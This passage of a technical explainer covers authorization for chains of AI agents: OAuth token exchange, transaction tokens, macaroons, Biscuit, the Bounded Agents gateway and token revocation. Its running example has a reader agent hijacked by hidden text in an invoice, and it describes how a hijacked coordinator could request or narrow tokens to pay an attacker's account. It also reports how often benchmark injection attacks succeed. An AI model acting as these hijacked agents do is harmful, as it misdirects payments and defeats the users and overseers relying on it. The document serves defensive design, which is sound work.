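The server's reply contains the new token, its type and usually its lifetime. If the server grants a different scope from the one requested, the reply must also include the granted scope. The server normally doesn't issue a refresh token, because the agent is exchanging one temporary credential for another.

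A request can name several services and several scopes, but the new token then grants every scope at every service. If the coordinator asked for "documents:read" and "payments:create" at both the reader and the payments agent, it would get four combinations of scope and service when it needs two, so it should make a separate request for each service.

"OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" lets each authorization server decide whether clients must authenticate before exchanging a token. It warns that without authentication, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others. Dana's company should therefore require the coordinator to authenticate with its X.509-SVID, and check that the actor token names the same agent as the SVID.

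### Impersonation and delegation

The new token can identify the caller in two ways. With impersonation, it names only Dana:

```
"sub": "dana"
```

With delegation, it also names the agent acting for her, in the `act` claim:

```
"sub": "dana",
"act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/coordinator" }
```

A service that receives an impersonation token treats the caller as Dana. The authorization server can still limit the token's scope and lifetime, so the agent need not get all of Dana's permissions. Impersonation suits older services that only support human users. But the payments agent could not apply a rule such as "people may approve €10,000, agents only €1,000", and its logs might show Dana making a payment she never saw. A `client_id` claim would reveal that an agent was involved, but it identifies only the latest program to request a token.

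The `act` claim can also record earlier agents. The outermost `act` names the current agent, and each earlier one appears one level further in. "OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" treats the earlier agents as information only and forbids services from considering them when deciding on access. If the bank learned that someone had hijacked the coordinator, it would violate the standard by refusing a payment because the coordinator appeared deeper in the chain. The company's authorization server would have to stop issuing tokens for such chains.

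Another claim, `may_act`, names a party that may act for the user in future. If Dana's original token names the coordinator in `may_act`, the authorization server can refuse when the reader tries to exchange a copy of that token.

### Invoice 1182 in two exchanges

Dana's web app calls the coordinator at 10:00 with a token that lasts 15 minutes. These are its main claims:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "coordinator",
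  "scope": "documents:read payments:create",
  "iat": 1796378400,
  "exp": 1796379300,
  "may_act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/coordinator" }
}
```

A minute later, the coordinator exchanges it for a token to call the payments agent. It also sends the invoice number in the `authorization_details` field. The new token lasts five minutes:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "payments-agent",
  "scope": "payments:create",
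  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "invoice_payment", "invoice": "1182" }
  ],
  "iat": 1796378460,
  "exp": 1796378760,
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/coordinator" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/payments-agent" }
}
```

The token no longer permits reading documents, and it covers only one invoice. In a separate exchange, the coordinator gets a token for the reader that permits "documents:read" but not payments.

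Twenty seconds later, the payments agent exchanges its token for one that the bank will accept. The authorization server adds the amount and the payee from the company's own records. The last token is valid for one minute:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "payments.bank.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "invoice_payment",
      "invoice": "1182",
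      "maximum": { "amount": "480.00", "currency": "EUR" },
      "payee": "supplier-0047"
    }
  ],
  "iat": 1796378480,
  "exp": 1796378540,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/coordinator" }
  }
}
```

Someone who stole this token would have a minute to pay a bill that the company already owes. Dana's original token is more useful to an attacker, who could exchange it for permission to pay other invoices. The exchange requires authenticating as the coordinator, which an attacker who has hijacked the coordinator can do.

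The tokens narrow at each step because the company configured its authorization server that way, which Jones and colleagues do not require. In both examples in their appendix, the new token has the same scope as the old one and expires later, by about 50 minutes in one and nearly an hour in the other. A company that wants authority to narrow at each step should have its server refuse any scope that the old token lacks and never let the new token expire after the old one. Some other token formats let the holder narrow a token without asking the issuer.

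Exchanging a token also doesn't cancel the original or link the new token to it. If the company cancels Dana's original token at 10:02, the payments agent's token will keep working until 10:06 unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation.

### Transaction tokens

Dana's original token can start many payments, as most access tokens can. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to begin a new transaction with a larger amount. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose replacing the access token with one tied to a single transaction as soon as a request enters a trust domain, which might be a company's internal network. For Dana's invoice, the process could work like this:

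1. Dana's web app sends her request and access token to a gateway, an ordinary program in front of the coordinator.
2. The gateway authenticates to the company's transaction token service. It sends the access token, the purpose of the request and the invoice number, using a form of token exchange.
3. The service checks that the gateway may make this request and that the purpose falls within the access token's scope. It looks up the amount and the payee, then returns a signed transaction token.
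4. The gateway calls the coordinator with the transaction token in a separate HTTP header, `Txn-Token`.
5. The coordinator passes the same token, unchanged, to the reader and the payments agent.
6. Each agent checks the signature, the trust domain and the expiry time, then decides whether the token covers what the caller wants.

The token might decode to this:

```
{
  "aud": "company.example",
  "sub": "dana",
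  "txn": "97c1b0e4",
  "scope": "invoice.pay",
  "req_wl": "spiffe://company.example/gateway",
  "tctx": {
    "invoice": "1182",
    "amount": "480.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "payee": "supplier-0047"
  },
  "rctx": { "req_ip": "192.0.2.14" },
  "iat": 1796378400,
  "exp": 1796378700
}
```

The `txn` claim identifies the transaction, and `req_wl` names the workload that requested the token. `tctx` holds the transaction's details, and `rctx` holds facts about the original request, such as Dana's network address. In this set-up, the company fixes the payee before any model has read the invoice.

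A thief who copies this token can't use it to pay invoice 1190, because changing the number would break the signature. They also can't use it as an access token at an OAuth service, because Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid this. A workload can ask the token service for a replacement, but the service must refuse if the old token has expired. The replacement must keep the same transaction identifier, user and trust domain. The draft also forbids the replacement from permitting more actions than the old token, a limit that ordinary token exchange doesn't impose.

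These limits hold only if the payments agent compares `tctx` with the request it receives. Tulshibagwale and colleagues leave that check to each service. A payments agent that checked only the signature and the scope would accept a token for invoice 1182 and pay invoice 1190.

An attacker can also repeat the same request. The payments agent can block this by accepting each `txn` value only once, as with DPoP proofs. The same rule would be inconvenient for the reader agent, because the coordinator may need to call it several times during one task.

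The token's audience is broader than in the two-exchange example, since every workload in the trust domain can accept it. The reader therefore receives a token that describes a payment. Tulshibagwale and colleagues say workloads must not use transaction tokens to prove their identity. The payments agent should therefore authenticate its caller separately, for instance with mTLS, and reject the reader if it presents the token.

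The company also has to control who can request these tokens. A workload without a token from the user may send an unsigned statement naming that user, and the token service may accept it. If the coordinator could make such requests, a malicious invoice might lead it to start a payment in Dana's name that she never requested. Tulshibagwale and colleagues suggest issuing tokens selectively, and Dana's company could issue them only to the gateway.

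Among the credentials close to becoming standards, the transaction token most resembles an interaction-scoped credential. It covers one task for a few minutes, but doesn't restrict the task to specific parties. The working group's last call for comments ended on 10 April 2026 (IETF, 2026). By 21 August the group had reached consensus on the draft and planned to submit it for approval in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that would replace the token at each handover between agents, while keeping the claims that name the user and the actor. No working group had adopted the extension as of May.

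### Calls between organisations

Now suppose the bank runs its own authorization server and no longer accepts tokens from the company's. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how an agent can carry a user's authority from one server to the other:

1. The payments agent finds the address of the bank's authorization server.
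2. It sends its current token to the company's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the bank's server. A grant is a signed JWT that the agent can trade for an access token.
3. The company's server checks the request and returns the grant.
4. The agent sends the grant to the bank's authorization server.
5. The bank's server checks the company's signature, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
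6. The agent uses that token to request the payment.

The two organisations must first agree to trust each other in this way. The bank keeps control of its own tokens, so it can grant less than the company asked for or refuse. If the bank then needs to call a third organisation, it can repeat the process.

Either server can change the claims. The company may know Dana as "dana" while the bank knows her by a customer number, so one of the servers has to translate. The company can also remove details that the bank doesn't need. The servers must check that the agent isn't asking for more access than its original token allowed.

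The grant is a bearer token, so a thief might use it at the bank's authorization server before the agent does. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest making the grant short-lived and single-use, and requiring the agent to authenticate to the bank's server. They also recommend naming only one authorization server in the grant. If it named two, the bank's server could present it to the other and obtain access in Dana's name. They advise against having the bank's server issue refresh tokens, which could let the agent keep its access after Dana has logged out of the company's system.

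The IETF had approved this method for publication by August 2026, when it was waiting for an editor. According to the approval notice from the IETF's steering group (IESG), *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, many implementations already exist, including one in Keycloak 26.5.

A simpler version suits applications that share a login system. Dana might use one company account to log in to both her invoice app and an outside accounting service. To get her accounting data, the invoice app would normally send her to an approval page, and the company's login system would have no record of the connection. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) instead has the app send proof of Dana's login to the login system, which issues a grant for the accounting service. The accounting service's authorization server then decides whether to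 exchange the grant for an access token. As of May 2026, the specification was still a working group draft.

The company can now see and block connections between applications. But Dana no longer gets an approval page for each new service, which could have alerted her to a request she didn't make. That is a reasonable tradeoff when a service only reads accounts, because frequent approval pages would teach her to ignore them. The company should still ask her to approve payments.

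### Can the bank verify the whole chain?

The bank's token in the two-exchange example lists the payments agent and the coordinator, but only the company's authorization server signed that list, so the bank has no signature from either agent. If the payment later passed to a third organisation, that organisation would have to trust the bank's account of what the company had told the bank.

The list also doesn't show whether any agent reduced the authority before passing it on. A token could list five agents that each passed on everything they received. A service that receives only the last token can't compare that token's scope with earlier ones.

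*AI Identity*, a survey of standards from April 2026, concludes that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace the authority back to the person who granted it. It gives two reasons. No widely used token format carries a chain that services can verify cryptographically. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for scopes, so a program can't reliably determine whether the bank's "transfer:initiate" is narrower than the company's "payments:create". Ordinary records may not be enough to trace the authority either. In a poll by the software company Gravitee, cited in the survey, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility of communication between their agents.

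The conclusion is too pessimistic about chains inside one company, where a single authorization server that every service already trusts can issue every token, record each exchange and enforce narrowing. The gap matters more when a chain crosses organisations, because each must rely on the other to have run its server honestly.

Several proposals try to close the gap. A month before the survey, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, proposed a `delegation_chain` claim that would let services verify each handover and prevent agents from gaining authority along the way. Three later drafts address other parts of the problem:

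| Draft | Date | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* | April 2026 | A consistent way to describe actors in different kinds of token |
| McGuinness (2026), in *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* | June 2026 | A short-lived token, bound to a key, that carries evidence of the chain into a token exchange |
| Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* | June 2026 | Six ways to record a chain, which differ in how much they disclose |

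All four are individual drafts without a working group's backing, and they overlap, so companies that pick different ones might be unable to read each other's chains. The second of the drafts by McGuinness is mainly for applications that share a login system, where trust is easier to establish.

As of August 2026, the more advanced standards had not closed the gap that *AI Identity* identified. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require a replacement transaction token to preserve the chain of workloads that requested it, but do not define how. Schwenkschuster and colleagues let authorization servers pass on the names of earlier services, but do not specify a format.

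A verified chain would make it easier to assign responsibility, but it would not show the hijacked reader's part in the attack on Dana's company. The chain behind the payment would run from Dana through the coordinator to the payments agent, omitting the reader because it passes on a false account number, not authority.

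## Should an agent narrow its own token or ask an issuer to do it?

With token exchange, the coordinator has to contact the company's authorization server whenever it needs a narrower token for another agent. A capability token instead states what its holder may do, and any holder can add restrictions before passing it on, without contacting the issuer. This is called offline attenuation. The service that receives the token can check that no holder has widened its permissions.

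### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token that consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. In a macaroon, each code becomes the key for the next one:

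```
sig0  = HMAC(root key, identifier)
sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), caveat_i)
```

Suppose the document store gives the coordinator a macaroon that permits reading any invoice. The coordinator wants the reader to open only invoice 1182, and only until 10:05, so it adds two caveats:

```
sig0 = HMAC(root key, "m-204")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "invoice = 1182")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "time < 10:05")
```

The coordinator sends the reader the identifier, both caveats and `sig2`, but keeps `sig0` and `sig1` to itself. A hijacked reader that wants to open invoice 1183 then has few options:

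| What the reader tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Delete "time < 10:05" | The shorter macaroon needs `sig1`, which the reader can't work out from `sig2` |
| Delete "invoice = 1182" | The new signature would need `sig0` as its key |
| Change 1182 to 1183 | This also needs `sig0` |
| Add "invoice = 1183" | The reader can compute a valid `sig3`, but no request can satisfy both invoice caveats |

To check a macaroon, the store uses its identifier to find the root key, recomputes the chain and compares the last code with the one it received. It then tests every caveat against the request. The reader can restrict the macaroon further because it has `sig2`, the key for the next caveat. But if the coordinator writes `sig0` to a log that the reader can open, the reader can read every invoice.

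A caveat can also require confirmation from another service. For example, a payment macaroon might require the company's approval service to confirm that Dana has agreed. The approval service issues a second macaroon, which can expire within seconds, as proof, and the agent sends both to the bank. The bank doesn't need a direct relationship with the approval service.

Macaroons have a serious drawback when several organisations are involved, because a service needs the root key to check a macaroon and anyone with that key can also create one. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the target service can verify their tokens, and say that macaroons' only real advantages over older public-key designs are efficiency and ease of adoption.

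*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) shows the danger of sharing such a key, though it tests a different design. In a simulated healthcare reimbursement that passed through four parties, the system rejected 14 of 15 attacks. But in a separate test, an authorised intermediary that held the shared HMAC key could alter the authority it had received and produce valid evidence for the altered version.

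### Biscuit

Biscuit is a token format that replaces the shared key with public-key signatures. A token consists of blocks, the first granting rights and the later ones restricting them. According to Biscuit's specification, each block also contains a public key for checking the next block. For Dana's invoice, the process works like this:

1. The company's authorization server writes a block that permits reading invoices. It creates a temporary key pair and signs the block, together with the temporary public key, using its own private key.
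2. The server sends the coordinator the signed block and the temporary private key.
3. The coordinator writes a second block that restricts the token to invoice 1182. It creates another temporary key pair and signs the block and the new public key with the private key from step 2.
4. The coordinator sends the reader both signed blocks and the newest private key, but leaves out the earlier one.
5. The document store checks the first signature with the server's public key and the second with the key in the first block. It also checks that the private key at the end of the token matches the last public key.

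If `sk` is a private key and `pk` the matching public key, the two signatures are, in simplified form:

```
sig0 = sign(sk0, block0 + pk1)
sig1 = sign(sk1, block1 + pk2)
```

The reader receives `sk2`, so it can add a third block. It can't remove the second block, because it would have to present the first one with `sk1`, which it never received. The store needs only the server's public key to check the token, and a service with only a public key can't forge tokens.

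Biscuit's restrictions are short logical queries, such as `check if resource("invoice-1182")`. A block can also contain statements of fact, so a hijacked reader could add a false statement that it may read invoice 1183. By default, the service's own rules don't use facts from added blocks, so this gives the reader no extra access.

Like a macaroon, a Biscuit is a bearer token. An agent can stop later holders from adding blocks by replacing the private key at the end of the token with a signature. Developers actively use the format, and its code changed as recently as November 2026, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Biscuit* page.

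### The case for narrowing offline

In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, Niyikiza (2026) argues that token exchange involves the authorization server in every handover. Each exchange takes a round trip to the server, and delegation stops if the server fails. An agent that narrows its own token offline can keep delegating when the connection is poor, and a service in another organisation can check the whole chain with one public key.

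Speed is the weakest of these reasons, because an agent usually waits much longer for its model than for a server on the same network. The ability to work across organisations matters more. The bank in Dana's example could check that each agent had passed on no more authority than it received, without relying on the company's account of the chain.

Offline narrowing also leaves the authorization server less exposed to attack, because the server can issue one token per task and isn't involved when agents pass it on. But the server's signing key is still as valuable to a thief.

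Niyikiza's tokens resemble Biscuits but are sender-constrained. Each token specifies its holder's public key, and the holder signs the next token in the chain. Madden (2026) objected on the IETF's OAuth mailing list that this design loses a useful property of macaroons. An agent that receives a narrowed macaroon can't recover the broader one, whereas an agent that receives one of Niyikiza's chains also gets copies of the broader tokens. Niyikiza (2026) replied that the copies are useless without the earlier holders' private keys. That holds as long as agents don't share keys. If the reader and the coordinator run under the same account and the reader can read the coordinator's key, it can use the coordinator's token.

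Advocates of offline narrowing sometimes overstate OAuth's faults. For example, *AIP* says token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, although the `act` claim can list the earlier agents. *AIP* does concede that OAuth is the better choice when people use services within a single organisation.

### The case for asking an issuer

An issuer can use information that the agent doesn't have. When the coordinator asks for a payment token, the company's authorization server can look up the supplier's account and refuse if someone has already paid the invoice. It can also check the recipient's identity and bind the new token to that recipient's key. With offline narrowing, the coordinator chooses the recipient, so a hijacked coordinator could give the token to the attacker.

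The issuer can also log every handover as it happens. With offline narrowing, a company learns of a new token only when somebody presents it to a service, so an agent could hand out dozens of tokens with no central record of them until they are used.

Shared spending limits are a particular problem when agents narrow tokens offline. Suppose the coordinator holds a token to spend up to €1,000 and gives each of two agents a token with the same limit. Neither token is broader than the original, so both pass every check, but the agents can spend €2,000 between them. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that offline attenuation cannot establish exclusive ownership of a budget. A party such as the issuer or the service that takes the payments has to keep a running total.

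South recommends token exchange for centrally managed systems and formats such as Biscuit for decentralised networks. Dana's company already runs an authorization server that all its agents can reach, so on that advice it should ask its issuer. A company whose agents work with many outside services has more reason to let them narrow their own tokens offline.

The two methods can also be combined. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the authorization server issue the first token, bound to the client's key, and that the client then delegate parts of it without contacting the server. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes another format for offline checks. Both are individual drafts, like Niyikiza's.

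### When the hijacked agent does the narrowing

The cryptography in macaroons and Biscuit prevents a holder from broadening a token, but it doesn't require the holder to narrow one. If an attacker hijacks the coordinator while it holds a token that covers every invoice, the coordinator can use that token or pass it on unchanged.

A hijacked agent can also narrow a token to suit the attacker. Suppose the coordinator may pay any supplier up to €10,000. It could create a token that permits only one payment, of €9,000, to an account that the attacker has added to the supplier list. This token is much narrower than the original and passes every check. Niyikiza acknowledges that a service has to trust the narrowing decisions of every agent in the chain. Limiting the chain's length reduces the number of agents the service must trust, but a single hijacked agent can still misuse a token this way.

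The token therefore has to be limited before it reaches an agent that might be hijacked. At Dana's company, the gateway in front of the coordinator could restrict the token to invoice 1182. The coordinator's program should then create the tokens for the reader and the payments agent before it reads the reader's report, because that report may contain the attacker's instructions.

An issuer doesn't automatically solve the problem either, because a hijacked coordinator will request the broadest token it can get, and an authorization server that grants anything within the original scope will issue it. The server helps only if it has information about the task that the agent can't change, such as which invoice Dana approved.

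### Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives the job of narrowing to a gateway outside the models. The gateway holds a signed record of what each agent may do in the current session, and every tool call has to pass through it. An agent's scope *S* has four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the combinations of actions it must not take (*X*). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope allowed for the second agent's role:

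```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

The issuer gives the second agent only the resources, actions and data that both the coordinator's scope and the second agent's role allow, and applies every prohibition from either. For example, if the coordinator may read invoices and request payments, and the second agent's role lets it read any document, the second agent may only read invoices. A hijacked coordinator can't skip the narrowing because the issuer calculates the new scope.

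Muruaga proves that an agent never has greater reach than the agent that delegated to it, provided each agent counts what earlier agents have used against the session's budget. But reach can stay the same at every delegation, so this guarantee does little for a company that defines its agents' roles too broadly.

Muruaga's gateway also tracks earlier actions in the session. An agent may need to read confidential files and to send email, but doing both could leak the files. A token that lists the two permissions separately would allow this. The gateway can block the email if the agent has already read a confidential file. It can also block longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it and sending the copy.

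Muruaga tested the design on InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo, three public collections of attacks on agents. In the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on whether an injection would have worked on the model.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
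| InjecAgent: direct harm through one action | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench: disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench: stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

These results depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate of data-theft attacks rose from 0% to 39.9%. The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strictest settings, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. On the banking tasks, the rate fell from 68.8% to 50.0% under the strictest settings.

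These figures are limited evidence about delegation. In the AgentDojo tests, the rules on combinations and on the purpose of the task accounted for most of the blocking. The evidence for narrowing between agents comes from 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers, and all 99 gave the expected result. Muruaga also wrote the adaptive attacks. One of them succeeded by splitting the theft across two sessions, because the gateway starts a new history for each session.

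Dana's invoice would also be a hard case for the combination rules. A rule against reading a document and then sending money would stop both the attack and the legitimate payment. Muruaga lets a company exempt a pair of actions that the declared task requires, but the rule would then allow payment to the attacker's account as well as the supplier's. The company would still need to limit the payee or use the gateway's option to require human approval for one exact payment.

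### A proposal for identity-bound tokens

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a version of offline narrowing for agents run by different organisations. Each token names the agent that may use it, and a service can ask the agent to prove its identity by signing a random value. The keys stay in a wallet, a separate program that the model can't read.

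Their example is booking a holiday in Paris. The user signs a token that gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a budget of $5,000. Atlas then gives a flight agent, Skyway, a token to reserve seats costing up to $1,500, and gives other agents tokens for hotels, restaurants and local transport. None of these tokens permits a purchase. Once the user approves the full plan, Atlas revokes them and issues new ones for the exact amounts. Each service checks the chain of signatures and refuses a token that is broader than the one before it in the chain.

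Subramanian and Sengupta, who work at Accenture Labs, call the design a proposal. They describe its components and messages in detail and argue that it can keep agents within enforceable limits, but they report no measurements or attack tests and release no code. They leave the payment itself to payment companies.

Checking each token against its parent doesn't limit what the agents spend in total. In the example, a hijacked Atlas could give every agent a $5,000 budget, and each token would pass the check. The user's approval of the final plan wouldn't prevent this if Atlas issued different tokens afterwards. To enforce the total, the payment companies would have to share a record of what the agents had spent.

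The proposal isn't fully offline either. Subramanian and Sengupta say that revoking a token is extremely hard or even impossible if services check it offline. They consider an online check worth the delay in most cases, but this restores some of the dependence on a central service that offline narrowing was meant to remove.

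## How long should a token last, and how is it cancelled early?

A token that services check offline normally works until it expires, so its lifetime determines how long a stolen copy is useful. A shorter lifetime reduces that time but makes agents depend more heavily on the server that issues their tokens, and it does little to stop an attacker who can get new tokens.

### How long a stolen copy works

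Suppose a thief copies a token at a random moment in its lifetime *T*. The copy will work for *T*/2 on average and *T* at most. If the attack takes time *d*, the chance that the copy lasts long enough is 1 − *d*/*T*, or zero if *d* is longer than *T*.

| Credential | Average time left | Longest time left | Chance of lasting ten seconds | Chance of lasting three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year key | 6 months | 1 year | Over 99.99% | 94% |
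| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 99.7% | 0% |
| Five-minute token | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 96.7% | 0% |

A program can send a fraudulent payment in well under ten seconds, so even a five-minute token gives Dana's company almost no protection against a thief who is ready to act. The company has to stop that theft by limiting the amount and payee the token allows or by binding the token to a key. A short lifetime works much better against slow thefts, such as copying a large archive or selling the credential.

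The average time left is higher if the thief copies the token from a running agent. Many programs renew a token halfway through its life, so the one they hold always has at least half its life left. The average is then three quarters of *T*, or 3 minutes 45 seconds for a five-minute token. A thief who finds a token in last month's log file can't use it, because it has already expired.

### An attacker who stays on the machine

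An attacker who controls the reader's machine can request new tokens just as the reader does, so they don't need to keep an old one working. Their access lasts until someone detects them and stops the renewals, and then for up to *T* more, until the last token expires. If detection takes 21 days, they have access for up to 21 days and five minutes with five-minute tokens, or up to 21 days and one hour with one-hour tokens.

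Short-lived tokens alone might not have ended the METR theft sooner, because the thief, who used a stolen key for three weeks, had also gained lasting access to the server. The intruder at Hugging Face also obtained newly issued tokens. Short lifetimes are even less of an obstacle to an attacker who controls the reader only through hidden text, since the reader's own program renews the tokens.

### The cost of frequent renewal

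If 10,000 agents each renew one token halfway through its life, the authorization server has to issue this many:

```
Five-minute tokens:  10,000 / 150 seconds   = about 67 a second
One-hour tokens:     10,000 / 1,800 seconds = about 6 a second
```

If each agent needs separate tokens for five services, both figures are five times higher. A large authorization server can handle these average rates, but peaks can be higher. If all 10,000 agents restart together after an update, they will also renew their tokens together unless their programs randomize the timing.

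Outages are a bigger problem. An agent that renews halfway through a token's lifetime can keep working for at least *T*/2 after the authorization server fails. During a ten-minute outage, agents with one-hour tokens would keep working, while every agent with five-minute tokens would lose access.

Differences between computers' clocks also matter more when tokens are short-lived. If a server allows three minutes of leeway for these differences, a one-hour token lasts 5% longer, but a five-minute token lasts 60% longer and a one-minute token works for four minutes. A company that wants very short lifetimes therefore has to keep its clocks accurate and reduce the leeway.

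Some tasks also take longer than a token lasts. South warns that agents on long tasks need a secure way to renew their access without gaining more permission than the task requires. An agent may lose access partway through a task, for example after paying an invoice but before recording the payment. Its program can reduce this risk by checking the token's remaining time before starting steps that need to be completed together.

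Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and worse to use "without eliminating risks".

### Cancelling a token at the authorization server

Cancelling a token before it expires is called revocation. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define a standard request for it. When the payments agent finishes a long job, it can send this, in simplified form:

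```
POST /revoke
Host: auth.company.example

token=(the payments agent's refresh token)
token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

The authorization server authenticates the agent, confirms that it issued the token to that agent, then cancels the token. It should also cancel any access tokens based on the same approval, if it supports doing so. The standard requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

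A revocation request is meant to cancel tokens that are no longer needed, such as after a user logs out or uninstalls an app. According to the standard, it is not generally meant to counter token theft. Only the client that received a token can cancel it this way, and an attacker who controls that client has no reason to.

Security staff therefore need another way to cut off a hijacked agent. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that a security tool could send to an authorization server to cancel all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. At Dana's company, that would interrupt every agent working for her, including those the attacker hadn't touched.

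Neither request reaches a bank that checks JWTs offline. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) describes how, in Microsoft's login and authorization service, an access token that an attacker already holds may still work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the user's account and revokes the refresh tokens.

The bank could look up every token through introspection, but Microsoft thinks this requires too many resources at its scale. The issuer could instead publish a list of cancelled tokens for services to download, but the bank would then learn of a cancellation only at its next download.

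### Detecting a stolen refresh token

Refresh-token rotation detects a theft only once the thief and the agent have both used the same token, so detection is faster when the agent renews more often.

Short-lived access tokens also limit the damage from a stolen refresh token, provided the agent is still running. Suppose a thief copies the payments agent's refresh token and uses it at 10:00. If the agent has five-minute access tokens and renews them halfway through their lifetime, it will present the same refresh token by 10:02:30. The server then cancels the replacement refresh token it gave the thief, but the thief's new access token still works until 10:05 if the bank checks it offline. With one-hour access tokens, the server might not detect the reuse until 10:30, and the thief's access token would work until 11:00.

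Rotation can also cause false alarms. If the network drops the server's reply, the agent never receives its new refresh token. When it tries again with the old one, the reuse looks like theft, and the agent may have to ask Dana for approval again.

The IETF's security guidance also allows servers to cancel refresh tokens automatically after a password change or logout. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a working group draft, separates the limit on how long a refresh token may go unused from the date when the user's approval ends. In one example, a user grants access for ten days, and the client must use its refresh token at least once every seven days. If the client uses it on day seven, the new expiry time is three days away. Neither the agent nor a thief can extend access past day ten unless the user renews the approval.

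A background agent may stop working when the user's approval expires. In Watson's draft, the server tells the client how long the approval will last, so the client can ask the user to renew it in time.

### Telling services directly

The Shared Signals Framework lets organisations send each other signed messages about security events. It defines how they agree on which events to send, which users or sessions to include and how to deliver the messages. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines the events. According to Tulshibagwale (2025), the OpenID Foundation published final versions of both in September 2025, after more than six years of work.

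Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define events for, among other things, a revoked session, a changed credential, a change in a token's claims and a change in risk level. The profile covers "robotic users" as well as people. If Dana's company discovered at 10:01 that someone had hijacked the payments agent, its authorization server could send the bank this message, again simplified:

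```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.company.example/",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example/",
  "jti": "5d0e7a13",
  "iat": 1796378461,
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "opaque",
    "id": "payments-agent-session-4410"
  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "policy",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Unexpected payment requests" },
      "event_timestamp": 1796378460
    }
  }
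}
```

The bank matches the session to the agent's tokens and refuses those tokens, even though their signatures are valid and they have not expired. It has to remember the event until the last affected token expires. Kasselman and colleagues require anyone who receives such a notice to stop using cached tokens and access decisions that are no longer valid.

Both sides need compatible software. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements and describes uses for three events: revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in whether a device meets security rules. It does not require every product to support all three, so the company should check which ones the bank's system can receive. If a message doesn't arrive, the token keeps working until it expires.

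### Microsoft's 28-hour tokens

Microsoft's version of this idea, continuous access evaluation, shows how well it works in a large system. When an administrator revokes a user's access, the process is as follows:

1. Entra ID, Microsoft's authorization server, sends an event to the service that the user's program calls.
2. The program presents its access token to the service.
3. The service finds the event, rejects the token and tells the program to get a new one.
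4. The program returns to Entra ID, which checks its rules again and makes the user log in.

The service can also notify Entra ID of changes, such as a user's move to a different network. Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, instead of the default one hour, because it expects events to end access when necessary. It says the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without affecting security.

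Insinuator's tests give reason to doubt the last part. Of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens the testers could inspect, only 33 supported the system. Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, and Azure Storage showed no sign of support. Only seven of the 33 supporting resources had tokens with the longer lifetime, which limits the problem.

The testers also measured how long four services took to reject a token after an event:

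| Service | Typical delay |
|---|---|
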